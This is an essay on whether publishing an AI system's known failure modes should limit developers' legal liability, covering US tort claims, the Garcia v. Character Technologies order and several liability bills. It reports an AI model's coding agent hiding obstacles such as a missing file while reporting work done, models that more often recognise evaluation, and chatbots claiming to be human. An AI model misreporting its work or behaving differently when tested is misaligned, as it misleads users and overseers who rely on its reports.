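# Whether disclosing a known failure mode should shield AI developers from liability

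## What a disclosed failure is and how it can enter a lawsuit

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems disclose many of the ways those systems fail in terms of service, short on-screen notices and long technical reports. When a failure that a company has already described harms someone, the company may argue that the description should reduce or remove its legal responsibility. The law has no single doctrine for this. "Known-limitation defence" is a convenient name for several separate arguments, and the same disclosure can help the company under one of them and the injured person under another.

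A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong. The most familiar is hallucination, in which an AI model presents false output as fact. A disclosure is any statement by the developer that a failure mode exists, from one line under a chat box to many pages of test results.

In November 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed a failure mode that fewer users would expect. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the post that launched two new models, reports that in two tests of honest reporting both models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (a program that carries out software tasks with little supervision), substantially reduce these omissions. OpenAI's technical report on the two models, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers the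 problem on a page titled "Blocker Deception" and includes the finding in the highlights at the front. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) goes through those highlights point by point in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Suppose a freelance programmer uses Codex to move a medical clinic's allergy records into new software. One source file is missing. Codex moves the rest and reports that the job is done, without mentioning the missing file. The programmer passes the report on. Some weeks later, a nurse sees no allergy on the screen and gives a patient a drug that puts the patient in intensive care. OpenAI had disclosed this failure mode before any of this happened, and the question is whether that disclosure should shield it from liability.

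The answer may differ for each person who could sue. The programmer is OpenAI's customer and agreed to its terms. The programmer is also a deployer, meaning someone who puts a developer's system to use, in this case for the clinic. The clinic dealt only with the programmer. The patient is a third party who never used the system or agreed to any terms.

### Where developers disclose failures

Terms of service are the most formal place for a disclosure because they are a contract. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January, cover individuals who use ChatGPT and the company's other services. Under "Accuracy", OpenAI attributes errors to "the probabilistic nature of machine learning" and warns that "Output may not always be accurate." Users agree not to treat output as their only source of fact or as a substitute for professional advice. They must also "evaluate Output for accuracy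 and appropriateness" for their use case, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it. In a later clause, written in capital letters, they accept that any use of output is at their "sole risk".

Other clauses in the same document would protect OpenAI even if it had disclosed nothing. The company offers its services "as is". It excludes liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits or lost data, and caps its total liability under the terms at the greater of $100 and what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Most disputes go to arbitration, a private hearing before one arbitrator instead of a court, unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening the account. Users give up jury trials and class actions. The limits on liability apply only as far as local law allows.

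None of this wording describes a particular failure mode. OpenAI's *Service Terms* go a little further for some products. The version current in June 2026 told users of ChatGPT for Healthcare to "always verify" its information, while the clause on Codex warned only that generated code might fall under someone else's licence. If the programmer had read both documents in full, they would have learned that output can be wrong, but not that an agent may report on a job and leave out the part it could not do. The clinic and the patient had no reason to read either document. Separate terms apply to businesses that build their own products on OpenAI's models, and to users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

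Notices inside the product reach more people, because anyone who types into the chat box has a chance to see them. The usual notice is a short line near the box saying that the system can make mistakes and that users should check important information. But a short line has room for only a very general warning, and people who read the output somewhere else may not see it. The nurse in the example looks at the clinic's software, where no such line appears. The output can also contradict the notice. In a Florida lawsuit over the chatbot app Character.AI, the complaint alleged that many of the app's characters insisted they were real people when users asked.

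Most of the detail is in model cards and system cards, in which developers describe a model's tests, intended uses, limits and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, runs to more than 70 pages and includes separate tests of deception in coding and of what the model tells users when its search tool is broken. A long card can still say little about a particular failure. The chapter on hallucinations is less than two pages long. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, complained to Fortune (2026) that the card gave "barely any details about the evaluation" behind OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a caution to the chapter on alignment that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

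Most readers of system cards are researchers, journalists, rival developers and, after an accident, lawyers. Mowshowitz remarks that many things "need to be in the system card in case something goes wrong", and skips the ones that hold no surprises. A programmer choosing a coding tool is unlikely to read more thoroughly. Even a careful reader learns only how often a model failed in tests, which may differ from how often it fails in real use. The difference is harder than usual to estimate for GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI also found that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated.

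### The claims a harmed person can bring

In the United States, most of the relevant law is state law, so the exact elements of a claim vary. The table gives the usual form of five claims and applies each to an example.

| Claim | What the claimant must show | How it might look |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed the claimant a duty of reasonable care and breached it, and the breach caused the harm. | The patient argues that a careful developer would have corrected the omissions before release. |
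| Design defect | A fault in the design, shared by every unit made to it, caused the harm. Many states also require proof of a reasonable alternative design: a safer one that the maker could have adopted at acceptable cost. | The patient points to GPT-6 Astra, which omitted obstacles less often in the same tests. |
| Failure to warn | The maker knew or should have known of a danger, gave no adequate warning or instructions, and an adequate one would have prevented the harm. | The programmer argues that a page in a system card is no warning to people who use Codex. |
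| Deception of consumers | The company made a claim, or left something out, in a way likely to mislead reasonable consumers, and the claimant lost something as a result. | The programmer cites the launch slogan, "A new standard for professional work". |
| Defamation | Someone communicated a false statement of fact about the claimant to another person, with at least negligence, and it damaged the claimant's reputation. | A chatbot tells an employer that a named job applicant has a criminal record, and the applicant has none. |

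People associate design defect claims with strict liability, which makes a maker liable for harm from a defective product however careful it was. These claims differ from negligence claims less in practice than in theory. In states that require a reasonable alternative design, the jury weighs costs against dangers much as it would in a negligence case.

The claims available also depend on the kind of loss. The patient has a bodily injury, which all the product claims cover. If the programmer and the clinic have lost only money, most US states restrict their tort claims (claims for civil wrongs outside contract) against a product's maker, so they must rely largely on their contracts. A coding agent's failure will often cost money without injuring anyone, so for many of Codex's users the contract is likely to matter more than product law.

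### What a disclosure can do in a case

A disclosure can satisfy a duty to warn only if it reaches the right person and describes the danger well enough for that person to act on it. A message in Codex at the end of each job, telling the user to check for steps the agent might have skipped, would come much closer than a sentence in the terms about accuracy. If a court finds the warning adequate, the failure-to-warn claim ends, but the patient can still argue in a design claim that OpenAI should have sold something safer, whether or not it came with a warning.

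A disclosure can also make it unreasonable to rely on the system's output. In many claims over misleading statements, the claimant has to show reasonable reliance, and OpenAI could answer the programmer by citing the clause on evaluating output before sharing it. The argument is weak against the patient, who relied on a nurse. In a defamation case, the claimant did not rely on the output. Someone else read it, and a developer would have to argue that this reader, having seen the notice, could not have taken the words as fact.

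Comparative fault reduces damages by the share of blame that falls on the injured person or on others, which gives a developer a partial defence. Suppose a jury puts the patient's loss at $1 million and assigns 60 percent of the blame to the programmer, who had agreed to check the output and did not, and 40 percent to OpenAI. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, OpenAI owes $400,000. Assumption of risk, an older doctrine, can defeat a claim completely, but it generally requires that the claimant knew of the particular danger and chose to face it. A general warning about accuracy is weak evidence that the programmer did so, and there is no evidence that the patient did.

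Contract terms can cap what a customer recovers, whether or not the customer knew of any danger. If the programmer has paid $200 a month for a full year, OpenAI's cap is $2,400; for someone on a free account, it is $100. A court might not enforce these terms against a particular user. The cap does not apply to the patient, who never agreed to it. But the same terms require customers that are businesses or organisations to indemnify OpenAI (cover its costs) when a third party sues over their use of the service. If the programmer worked through a company, the patient could recover in full from OpenAI, and OpenAI could then require that company to cover the cost.

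A legislature could also directly protect developers who disclose failures by creating a safe harbour, a statutory rule that gives immunity to those who meet set conditions. Some AI bills propose such rules. The scope of the immunity would depend on which claims and claimants the statute covered.

These uses all favour the developer, but the last one favours the claimant, because a company that publishes a failure can hardly deny that it knew of it. In a negligence or failure-to-warn case, proof of that knowledge makes it much harder for the developer to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. OpenAI could therefore use a page of its system card to win its argument with the programmer over the warning, and the patient's lawyer could read the same page to the jury as evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger.

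The Florida lawsuit over Character.AI, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, shows how much a record of known dangers can matter. Megan Garcia sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking with chatbots that played characters from *Game of Thrones*. One of her claims was that Google had aided and abetted the app's maker. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida explained in her *Order* (2025) that this claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, and that carelessness or even recklessness in not knowing is not enough.

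Garcia alleged that the app's model grew out of LaMDA, an earlier Google chatbot model, and that Google's internal reports had revealed LaMDA's defects. According to her complaint, Google employees had raised the concern that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text" such models produce. Conway compared the allegations with an earlier case in which a bank's internal report on a fraudster's accounts had supported an inference that the bank knew of the fraud. She held that Garcia's allegations, if true, went beyond ignored red flags and could support the inference that Google knew the app was defective. Unlike those internal reports, a system card is public, so a claimant can obtain it without a court order.

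Google had argued that aiding and abetting cannot rest on product liability, since a maker can be strictly liable without knowing of the defect. Conway rejected this in a footnote because a claimant who need not prove knowledge for one claim can still prove it for another. OpenAI's patient would therefore use the system card differently depending on the claim. Under strict liability for a design defect, the patient would not need to prove knowledge and would use the card mainly to show what the defect was.

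### Product or service

Strict liability for defects applies to products, while someone harmed by a service usually has to prove negligence. This matters for a known-limitation defence because a developer accused of negligence can present its disclosures as part of the care it took, but under strict liability that care is in principle irrelevant. Software doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is intangible, users may download it or open it in a browser, and the company keeps changing it.

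Character Technologies relied on that last feature. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* recounts the company's argument that strict product liability could not apply to its chatbot because it was software and not a tangible good. On 21 May 2025, Conway refused to dismiss the claim on that ground. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects" in the app. She therefore treated the app as a product for claims that arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

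That limit, which the law firm Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* also stresses, is hard to apply. In Garcia's case the alleged defect was the human-like design of the characters: they stammered, showed an ellipsis as if typing, and claimed to be people. Those are features of an app, though the user encounters them mostly as words. The omission in the clinic example is harder to classify. The patient would call it a defect in how OpenAI trained the model and set up Codex. OpenAI could reply that the complaint is about the content of one misleading report. The patient's argument seems stronger, because the omission recurs across tasks and OpenAI's own tests measure it as a property of the model, but Conway's order does not settle the question.

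Conway also let Garcia proceed against Google as a component maker, based on the allegation that Google contributed technology to the app and helped build its models into it. This matters to any developer whose model runs inside another company's product. Under the rule Conway applied, a component maker can be liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product and that step made the product defective. She counted Google's cloud services towards substantial participation because Garcia alleged that Character Technologies could not have built or maintained the app without them. On the separate claim of aiding and abetting, she also gave weight to the allegation that Google had tailored those services to the app maker's needs. A developer that sells the same access to every customer would have a stronger answer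 to that claim.

Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss. At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks whether they could support a valid claim. The decision was therefore not on the merits, as The Dispatch explains, and Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the death. She dismissed the claims for intentional infliction of emotional distress, Futurism reports, and said only that she was "not prepared" at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech under the First Amendment.

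Garcia reached a settlement with Character Technologies, its founders and Google before trial, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026 that Clare Duffy of CNN reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The defendants also settled four other cases. The judge then dismissed the suit, and JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* notes that the parties had 90 days to complete the agreement or, for good cause, to reopen the case. When the parties settled, no appeal court had reviewed the product ruling and no jury had heard evidence of what Google knew.

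Commentators disagree about how significant the order is. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* takes it as a sign that existing law can deal with harm from AI without new doctrines. Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025) suggests that early wins like this may give claimants "false hope". Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, places the order in a wider trend. It says that courts had already allowed design claims against social media platforms, whose owners had also argued that they ran services, by looking at what the software does instead of what category it falls into. That trend makes Conway's approach more likely to last than a single settled case would suggest. The trend does not bind other judges, though, and the patient in the clinic example would probably have to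 argue the question again from the beginning.

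## The case for immunity in exchange for publishing limitations

Megan Garcia's lawsuit ended without an appeals court ruling on whether a chatbot is a product, so the next claimant and developer will have to litigate the question again. A legislature could settle it in advance by offering developers immunity for harm caused by their systems' known failures in exchange for publishing those failures. Two American bills propose versions of this. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools. Illinois Senate Bill 3444, from February 2026, would protect the developers of the largest models after a catastrophe. Neither has become law, and the first is much easier to defend than the second.

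### What the public would get in return

Users know little about the AI tools they buy. The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, a bill before the U.S. Congress, states in its findings that many AI systems operate "with limited transparency regarding their capabilities, limitations, and default instructions". This makes it hard for professionals to judge where a tool is suitable and for courts to divide responsibility after an error. If every maker of legal research software published where its product fails, a tax lawyer could avoid the one that invents citations in tax cases. A general warning in the terms of service that output may be wrong would not help the lawyer choose.

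Supporters also want responsibility to rest with the person who can check the output. Unlike the developer, a doctor can examine the patient and a lawyer can read the client's contract, and both already owe a duty of care. The press release *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) lists physicians, attorneys, engineers and financial advisers as people who must "verify the system's outputs, and stand behind the advice they deliver". On this view, the bill only confirms a responsibility that professionals already have.

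Immunity in exchange for publishing limitations could also make liability more predictable. According to the same release, "a patchwork of state-by-state liability standards" discourages investment in tools for professionals. A developer that sells one model in fifty states cannot easily estimate how juries in each state will judge its design. It is simpler to determine whether a document exists and is up to date, and a judge could often do so early in a case.

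The best argument for the bargain is that it would give companies a reason to disclose failure modes, though the bill's sponsor, Senator Lummis, hardly makes it. Under present law, a page in a system card can help a claimant prove that the company knew of the danger, so a cautious company lawyer has a reason to recommend saying less. Immunity would reverse that advice, because the company could be liable for a failure mode it left out. Lummis came close to this argument when she wrote on X that "we can't let labs write the rules in the shadows" (quoted in VentureBeat, 2025). She also says the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI", and its conditions narrow the protection considerably.

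### The RISE Act, clause by clause

The immunity covers errors by an AI product only when a "learned professional" uses it to provide professional services to a client. A learned professional holds a licence or similar authorisation, owes clients a duty of care under professional standards, and exercises independent judgement when using tools. In the clinic example, the Act would not protect OpenAI, because the freelance programmer who used Codex has no such licence and the nurse never used Codex. It also would not have protected Character Technologies against Garcia, whose son used the app on his own.

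"Developer" covers anyone who trains or modifies a product, controls its design, or sells it under their own name. A start-up that puts its brand on a medical tool and the company whose model runs inside the tool could therefore both qualify for immunity, if each met the conditions.

An "error" includes false, misleading or incomplete output, and material omissions, but only where "a reasonable developer could foresee" that they would cause harm. It also includes a failure to do something the product represents itself as able to do. The foreseeability condition seems odd at first, because negligence usually covers foreseeable harm, and the immunity would remove liability for exactly the mistakes that a careful developer should have anticipated.

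To qualify, a developer must publish two documents before deployment and keep them up to date. One of these, the model card, must describe training data sources, evaluation methods, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards against errors. The bill requires the card to be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", so a thin card would meet the standard if the whole industry published thin cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, which has less than two pages on hallucinations, might well pass.

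The second document, the model specification, requires more disclosure. It covers the system prompt (the hidden instructions a model receives before a user's question), any constitution or similar guiding document used in training, and the guidance developers give to the people who rate a model's answers. Developers may redact trade secrets only if they are unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, advised Lummis's office on the draft and "tentatively" endorsed it, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads its policy work and helped write the scenario *AI 2027*. VentureBeat reports that Kokotajlo still feared companies would redact too much. He also pointed out that a company can decline the bargain, accept liability and keep its specification secret, which may be the most likely outcome where the secrets matter most.

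The developer must also give professionals "clear and conspicuous documentation" of the product's "known limitations, failure modes, and appropriate domains of use". This clause comes closest to a known-limitation defence. It requires the developer to describe each failure mode but not to repair it, however serious the failure or cheap the repair.

After deploying a new version or discovering a new and material failure mode, the developer has 30 days to update its documents. Kokotajlo thought this could be too long in a crisis. A developer that misses the deadline loses immunity only if the harm comes after the deadline and the missed update is a proximate cause of it, meaning a cause close enough to the injury for the law to count it. VentureBeat incorrectly reported that missing the deadline is enough to end the immunity.

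The RISE Act gives no protection for recklessness or wilful misconduct. It does not define recklessness, but in most states the word means roughly that someone knew of a serious risk and went ahead regardless, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. The Act would override other state-law claims against an immune developer, except those based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work.

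The bill was to take effect on 1 December 2025, but Congress has not acted on it. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, lists no co-sponsors and no action since the bill's introduction. The bill was still with the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, a senator will have to reintroduce it.

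### A published dosage error

Suppose a company sells a tool that recommends drug doses to doctors. The company's tests show that the tool sometimes recommends twice the safe dose for patients with failing kidneys. The company describes the fault in its model card and in a notice to doctors but does not fix it. A doctor follows one of the unsafe recommendations, and the patient suffers permanent nerve damage.

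The doctor is a learned professional, the patient is a client, and the double dose is an error whose harm a reasonable developer could foresee. If the company's other documents are in order, the patient can recover from it only by proving recklessness or one of the other exceptions. The patient would cite the notice as evidence that the company knew about the fault for months and kept selling the tool. The company would cite the same notice as evidence that it cared about the risk, because it warned every doctor who used the tool. The company probably has the better argument if nobody yet knows how to correct the fault, and a much worse one if an engineer could have corrected it in an afternoon. A court would still have to decide how easy the fix was, so the rule would be less clear than supporters promise when a developer publishes a fault and doesn't correct it.

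The patient can still sue the doctor, and that claim looks strong if the doctor read the notice and ignored it. But malpractice generally requires negligence, and a jury might find that a careful doctor could have made the same mistake, for example because the notice was confusing. In that case, nobody compensates the patient. The bill provides no compensation fund and does not require developers or doctors to carry insurance.

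A doctor who has to pay probably could not recover part of the money from the company, because the immunity covers civil liability in general. The patient may also recover less, because some states let juries assign a share of the blame to a company that nobody can sue. In such a state, a patient with a $1 million loss could collect only $600,000 if the jury assigned 40 percent of the blame to the immune company.

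Timing also matters. Suppose the company discovers the fault on 1 March, some time after release, so its deadline for an update is 31 March.

| What happens next | Likely result under the RISE Act |
|---|---|
| The company publishes nothing, and the injury occurs on 20 March. | Immune, because the 30 days have not run out. |
| It publishes nothing, and the injury occurs on 20 April. The doctor reads every update and would have lowered the dose. | Not immune, because the missed update caused the harm. |
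| It publishes nothing, and the injury occurs on 20 April. The doctor never opens the documentation. | Immune, because an update would have changed nothing. |
| It publishes the fault on 30 March and never corrects it. The injury occurs a year later. | Immune, unless leaving the fault in place was reckless. |
| The patient uses the tool at home, without a doctor. | Not immune, because no professional was involved. |

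The third row is hard to justify, because a developer that stays silent is better off when doctors are less attentive. The patient could argue that a company hiding a known failure mode never met the basic duty to document failure modes and so had no immunity to lose. The text allows this reading, but a court may reject it because it would make the separate rule on causation nearly pointless. Congress could fix this part of the bill with one sentence making immunity depend on a timely update, regardless of what the doctor would have done with it.

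### The comparison with prescription drugs

American courts already apply reasoning similar to that behind the RISE Act to prescription drugs. Ordinarily, a maker must warn the people who use its product. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug maker meets that duty by adequately warning the doctor, who then decides what to prescribe and what to tell the patient. A federal appeals court coined the phrase in *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966), a case about a drug that had damaged a patient's eyesight. The doctor knows both the drug and the patient and can judge whether the drug suits that patient, whereas a leaflet has to be written for everybody. The patient also needs the doctor's prescription to get the drug.

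The doctrine is good support for treating the professional as the right audience for a warning about an AI tool. It doesn't support immunity, because it changes only who must receive the warning. If the warning to the doctor is inadequate, the patient can still sue the drug maker. The doctrine doesn't affect claims over a contaminated batch, and many states make it hard to challenge a drug's design, but under other rules. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), Diana Levine had lost part of an arm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug by a risky method. The drug's label warned about the danger, and the US Food and Drug Administration had approved it. A jury still found the warning inadequate, and the US Supreme Court upheld the award against the drug's maker. The RISE Act would give a software company more protection than that maker got from federal approval of its label.

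The FDA also examines clinical trials and the wording of the label before a company can sell a new drug, whereas no official has to read a model card. The FDA does review some medical software, but the immunity would not depend on that review. The bill's nearest equivalent is public scrutiny by researchers, rival companies and journalists, who could read the documents and object. This scrutiny has some value, but it usually comes after release, and outsiders cannot easily tell which failure modes the developer has left out.

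Doctors spend years learning how drugs work, drug labels follow a standard format, and a drug's molecule doesn't change from month to month. No comparable training prepares a doctor, let alone an accountant or an engineer, to judge a model card, and the developer can change the model behind a tool at any time. A wrong answer may also look exactly like a right one, so the only way to check it is to redo the work, and then the tool has saved no time.

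Who chooses the tool may matter more than either of these. A doctor picks a drug for a particular patient, but a hospital's purchasing department often picks the software, and the AI may come built into a records system that the doctor has to use. The doctor would carry the liability without having made the choice that publication was supposed to improve. Courts have limited the drug rule where the doctor plays a smaller role. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a federal appeals court required a direct warning for a polio vaccine that a public clinic gave without a doctor's individual judgement. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), New Jersey's highest court made an exception for drugs that companies advertise directly to consumers. A version of the RISE Act that followed these cases would withhold immunity whenever the professional had no real say in choosing the tool.

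### Illinois SB 3444

Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois Senate on 4 February 2026. The bill would shield developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms" if they met certain conditions, even when no professional stood between the AI and the victim. It defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million worth of computing.

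A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model causes or "materially enables". The harm must result from either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model that occurs without meaningful human intervention and would be a crime if a person did it.

Oddly, these thresholds can protect a developer only when the harm is large enough. Suppose a model helps an amateur make a nerve agent. If the attack kills or seriously injures 99 people and destroys little property, the bill gives the developer no protection. If it kills or seriously injures 100, the developer may be immune from liability for all of them. The likely reason is that damages on that scale could bankrupt almost any company, but the bill has no findings to explain it. A cap on damages or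 compulsory insurance would address that problem and still leave victims some compensation.

The developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and it must publish two documents. The first, a safety and security protocol, summarises at a high level how the developer tests for critical harms, which thresholds it uses, how it reduces the risks, whether outsiders check the work and how it protects unreleased models from theft. If the developer deploys the model itself, the protocol must also cover monitoring after release. The second, a transparency report published when the model comes out, summarises the test results and the steps taken in response.

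To qualify for immunity, a developer must publish its safety protocol and must also have "adhered to" it before release. Many summaries leave out the second condition, including the official synopsis on the Illinois General Assembly's page *SB3444* (2026). *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, Fortune, 2026) describes a required public safety plan with no means of enforcement. Under the second condition, however, a company that promised to test whether its model could help make a bioweapon, and then skipped the test, could lose its immunity. But the enforcement would come in court, after the disaster, and the victims would need the company's internal records to show what it had skipped. The condition also ends at release, so a company could publish a plan for monitoring its model, abandon the plan a week after launch, and still satisfy this part of the bill.

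The bill sets no minimum level of safety for models. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and has to give only "an illustrative summary of the potential actions" it may take when a model reaches one. A developer whose protocol left release to its own discretion could find that its model had passed the highest threshold, report the result, release the model anyway and keep its immunity unless the exclusion for recklessness applied. Developers may also make "appropriate redactions" to both documents to protect security, trade secrets or proprietary information. Unlike the RISE Act, SB 3444 does not require them to explain what they removed.

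Developers can avoid even these conditions in several ways. A developer needs no new documents for a model if it does not reasonably foresee a material difference in capabilities or risks from one it has already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a broadly similar protocol also counts as compliant if it either agrees to follow the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice, or has an agreement giving a US federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation. The agency agreement must let the government release information about evaluations of publicly released models, but the models do not have to pass any test. Compliance with another state's "substantially similar" framework would also count. If the federal government adopted overlapping requirements, the whole Act, including the immunity, would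 cease to apply.

Little of the case for the RISE Act applies to harms such as chemical attacks. People injured in an attack did not choose the model that helped the attacker and never saw its output, so publishing its limitations cannot help them pick a better tool or check an answer. That leaves the arguments from predictability and candour, which have to justify immunity for the worst outcomes the industry can produce.

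### The dispute over SB 3444

At a subcommittee hearing on 9 April 2026, Cunningham presented SB 3444 as an OpenAI initiative. Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, reports that Jarrett Catlin of TechNet, a technology trade group, warned against a patchwork of state laws that smaller companies would struggle to follow. That concern barely applies to this bill, since a small company is unlikely to spend $100 million on computing for one model. Catlin added that Illinois might become a "compliance outlier" that some companies would leave.

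The subcommittee also heard bills that would expand liability. One would make companies liable for physical or financial harm when a chatbot gives wrong or dangerous information, and another would define AI as a product. Bethany Abbate of the Software and Information Industry Association opposed treating AI as a product, arguing that the technology changes constantly and that liability for the ideas it produces would violate the First Amendment.

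OpenAI told Wired that it supported SB 3444's approach because it reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology. Its rival Anthropic opposed the bill that same month. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told Munis that a transparency law should not be "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic backed another bill, SB 3261, which would have required published plans for public safety and child protection.

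Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach of SB 3444 "pretty indefensible". Weil argued that it would give developers nearly total protection from liability for extreme events in return for a very weak requirement. Anat Lior of Drexel University objected to the bill's standard of fault, which would protect any developer that had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Lior said that liability for highly dangerous activities typically does not depend on the defendant's state of mind. It is uncertain whether courts would treat AI development as such an activity, but Lior's criticism holds even if they would not, because the bill would also rule out ordinary negligence claims.

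OpenAI backed away from the safe harbour in May, when the company's Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote to the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", according to *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Niedermeyer said OpenAI had testified for the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety and a path towards national standards. OpenAI had been silent on the safe harbour, and "some took it as an endorsement of a no liability framework".

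That explanation is difficult to reconcile with the bill's text. Under the bill, developers had to publish a protocol and a report only if they wanted immunity. OpenAI may have cared more about the national standards than about immunity, but removing the safe harbour alone would also have removed the transparency that OpenAI supported.

SB 3444 has not come to a vote. On 22 May 2026 the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee, the last action listed on the legislature's page for the bill. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current General Assembly ends in January 2027.

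### What Illinois enacted instead

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, a stronger bill that Transformer traces back to SB 3261. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*), and it became the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act omits SB 3261's child-protection provisions.

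From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. They must also hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, and must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Frontier developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may redact published documents for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety, but they must describe and justify what they remove, as far as those reasons allow, and keep the originals for five years. A developer can include its transparency report in a system card.

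Like SB 3444, SB 315 requires no particular safety level and lets the developer define its own thresholds. But the developer must keep complying with the framework after release, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The Act gives injured people no right to sue over a violation, but it preserves existing law by providing that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies". An injured person in Illinois can therefore bring the same claims as before, and a developer gains no immunity by publishing what the Act requires.

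SB 315 weakens the case for SB 3444 because it requires developers to disclose much of the same information, adds an audit and leaves victims' claims intact. Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, said in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats that it "replaces blind trust with verifiable disclosure". Two of the largest developers accepted those terms without being offered a liability shield, so Illinois did not need to grant immunity to get disclosure.

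This objection is weaker against the RISE Act. The catastrophic risks in SB 315 involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A dosing tool that injures one kidney patient at a time falls far below that threshold, and Illinois does not require its maker to publish the fault. Congress could order developers to disclose everyday failures like this, as Illinois did for catastrophic ones. Until a legislature does, the RISE Act would give doctors information that SB 315 does not, but their patients would lose most claims against the developer in exchange.

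## The case for treating a clear warning as reasonable care

A developer can argue under existing negligence law that its warnings should protect it, because the law requires only reasonable care and some failures remain however careful the developer is. Suppose a research tool that runs on a language model invents a source in one answer out of 200, and nobody knows how to prevent this without making the tool refuse half the questions it now answers well. The developer has cut the error rate as far as it reasonably can, and it tells users plainly that errors remain. On this view, the law can require nothing more of the developer, short of withdrawing the tool.

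The argument helps only developers that both disclose a failure and make a reasonable effort to fix it. A warning is not enough if the developer could have removed the failure cheaply.

Users can also often check an answer more easily than the developer can. Someone who wants a summary of a contract usually has the contract, while the developer would have to verify millions of answers on every subject before anyone saw them. Supporters argue that making developers pay for every error, however careful they were, would amount to banning a useful tool, because no language model is free of errors.

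### Two comments from 1965

American lawyers had a version of this argument long before chatbots existed. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes Restatements, which summarise state law and which courts often adopt. Section 402A of its Second Restatement of Torts, from 1965, which most states adopted, made sellers strictly liable for physical harm from products that were defective and unreasonably dangerous. The Institute's official comments limited that liability in two relevant ways.

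Under comment j of the 1965 Second Restatement, a seller who gives a warning "may reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded", and a product that is safe for anyone who follows the warning is not defective. Silverglate, in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts*, explains that this let manufacturers defend a product's design by pointing to its instructions. The Institute rejected that reasoning in its Third Restatement, but many states still use the 1965 text.

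Comment k covers products that nobody can make safe in the present state of knowledge. Its main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which could seriously harm recipients. Untreated rabies is almost always fatal, so doctors were right to use the vaccine anyway. Under comment k, such a product is not defective if the maker prepares it properly and gives a proper warning. Courts have applied the comment mostly to drugs and medical devices. Some extend it to every prescription drug, while others first weigh each drug's risks and benefits.

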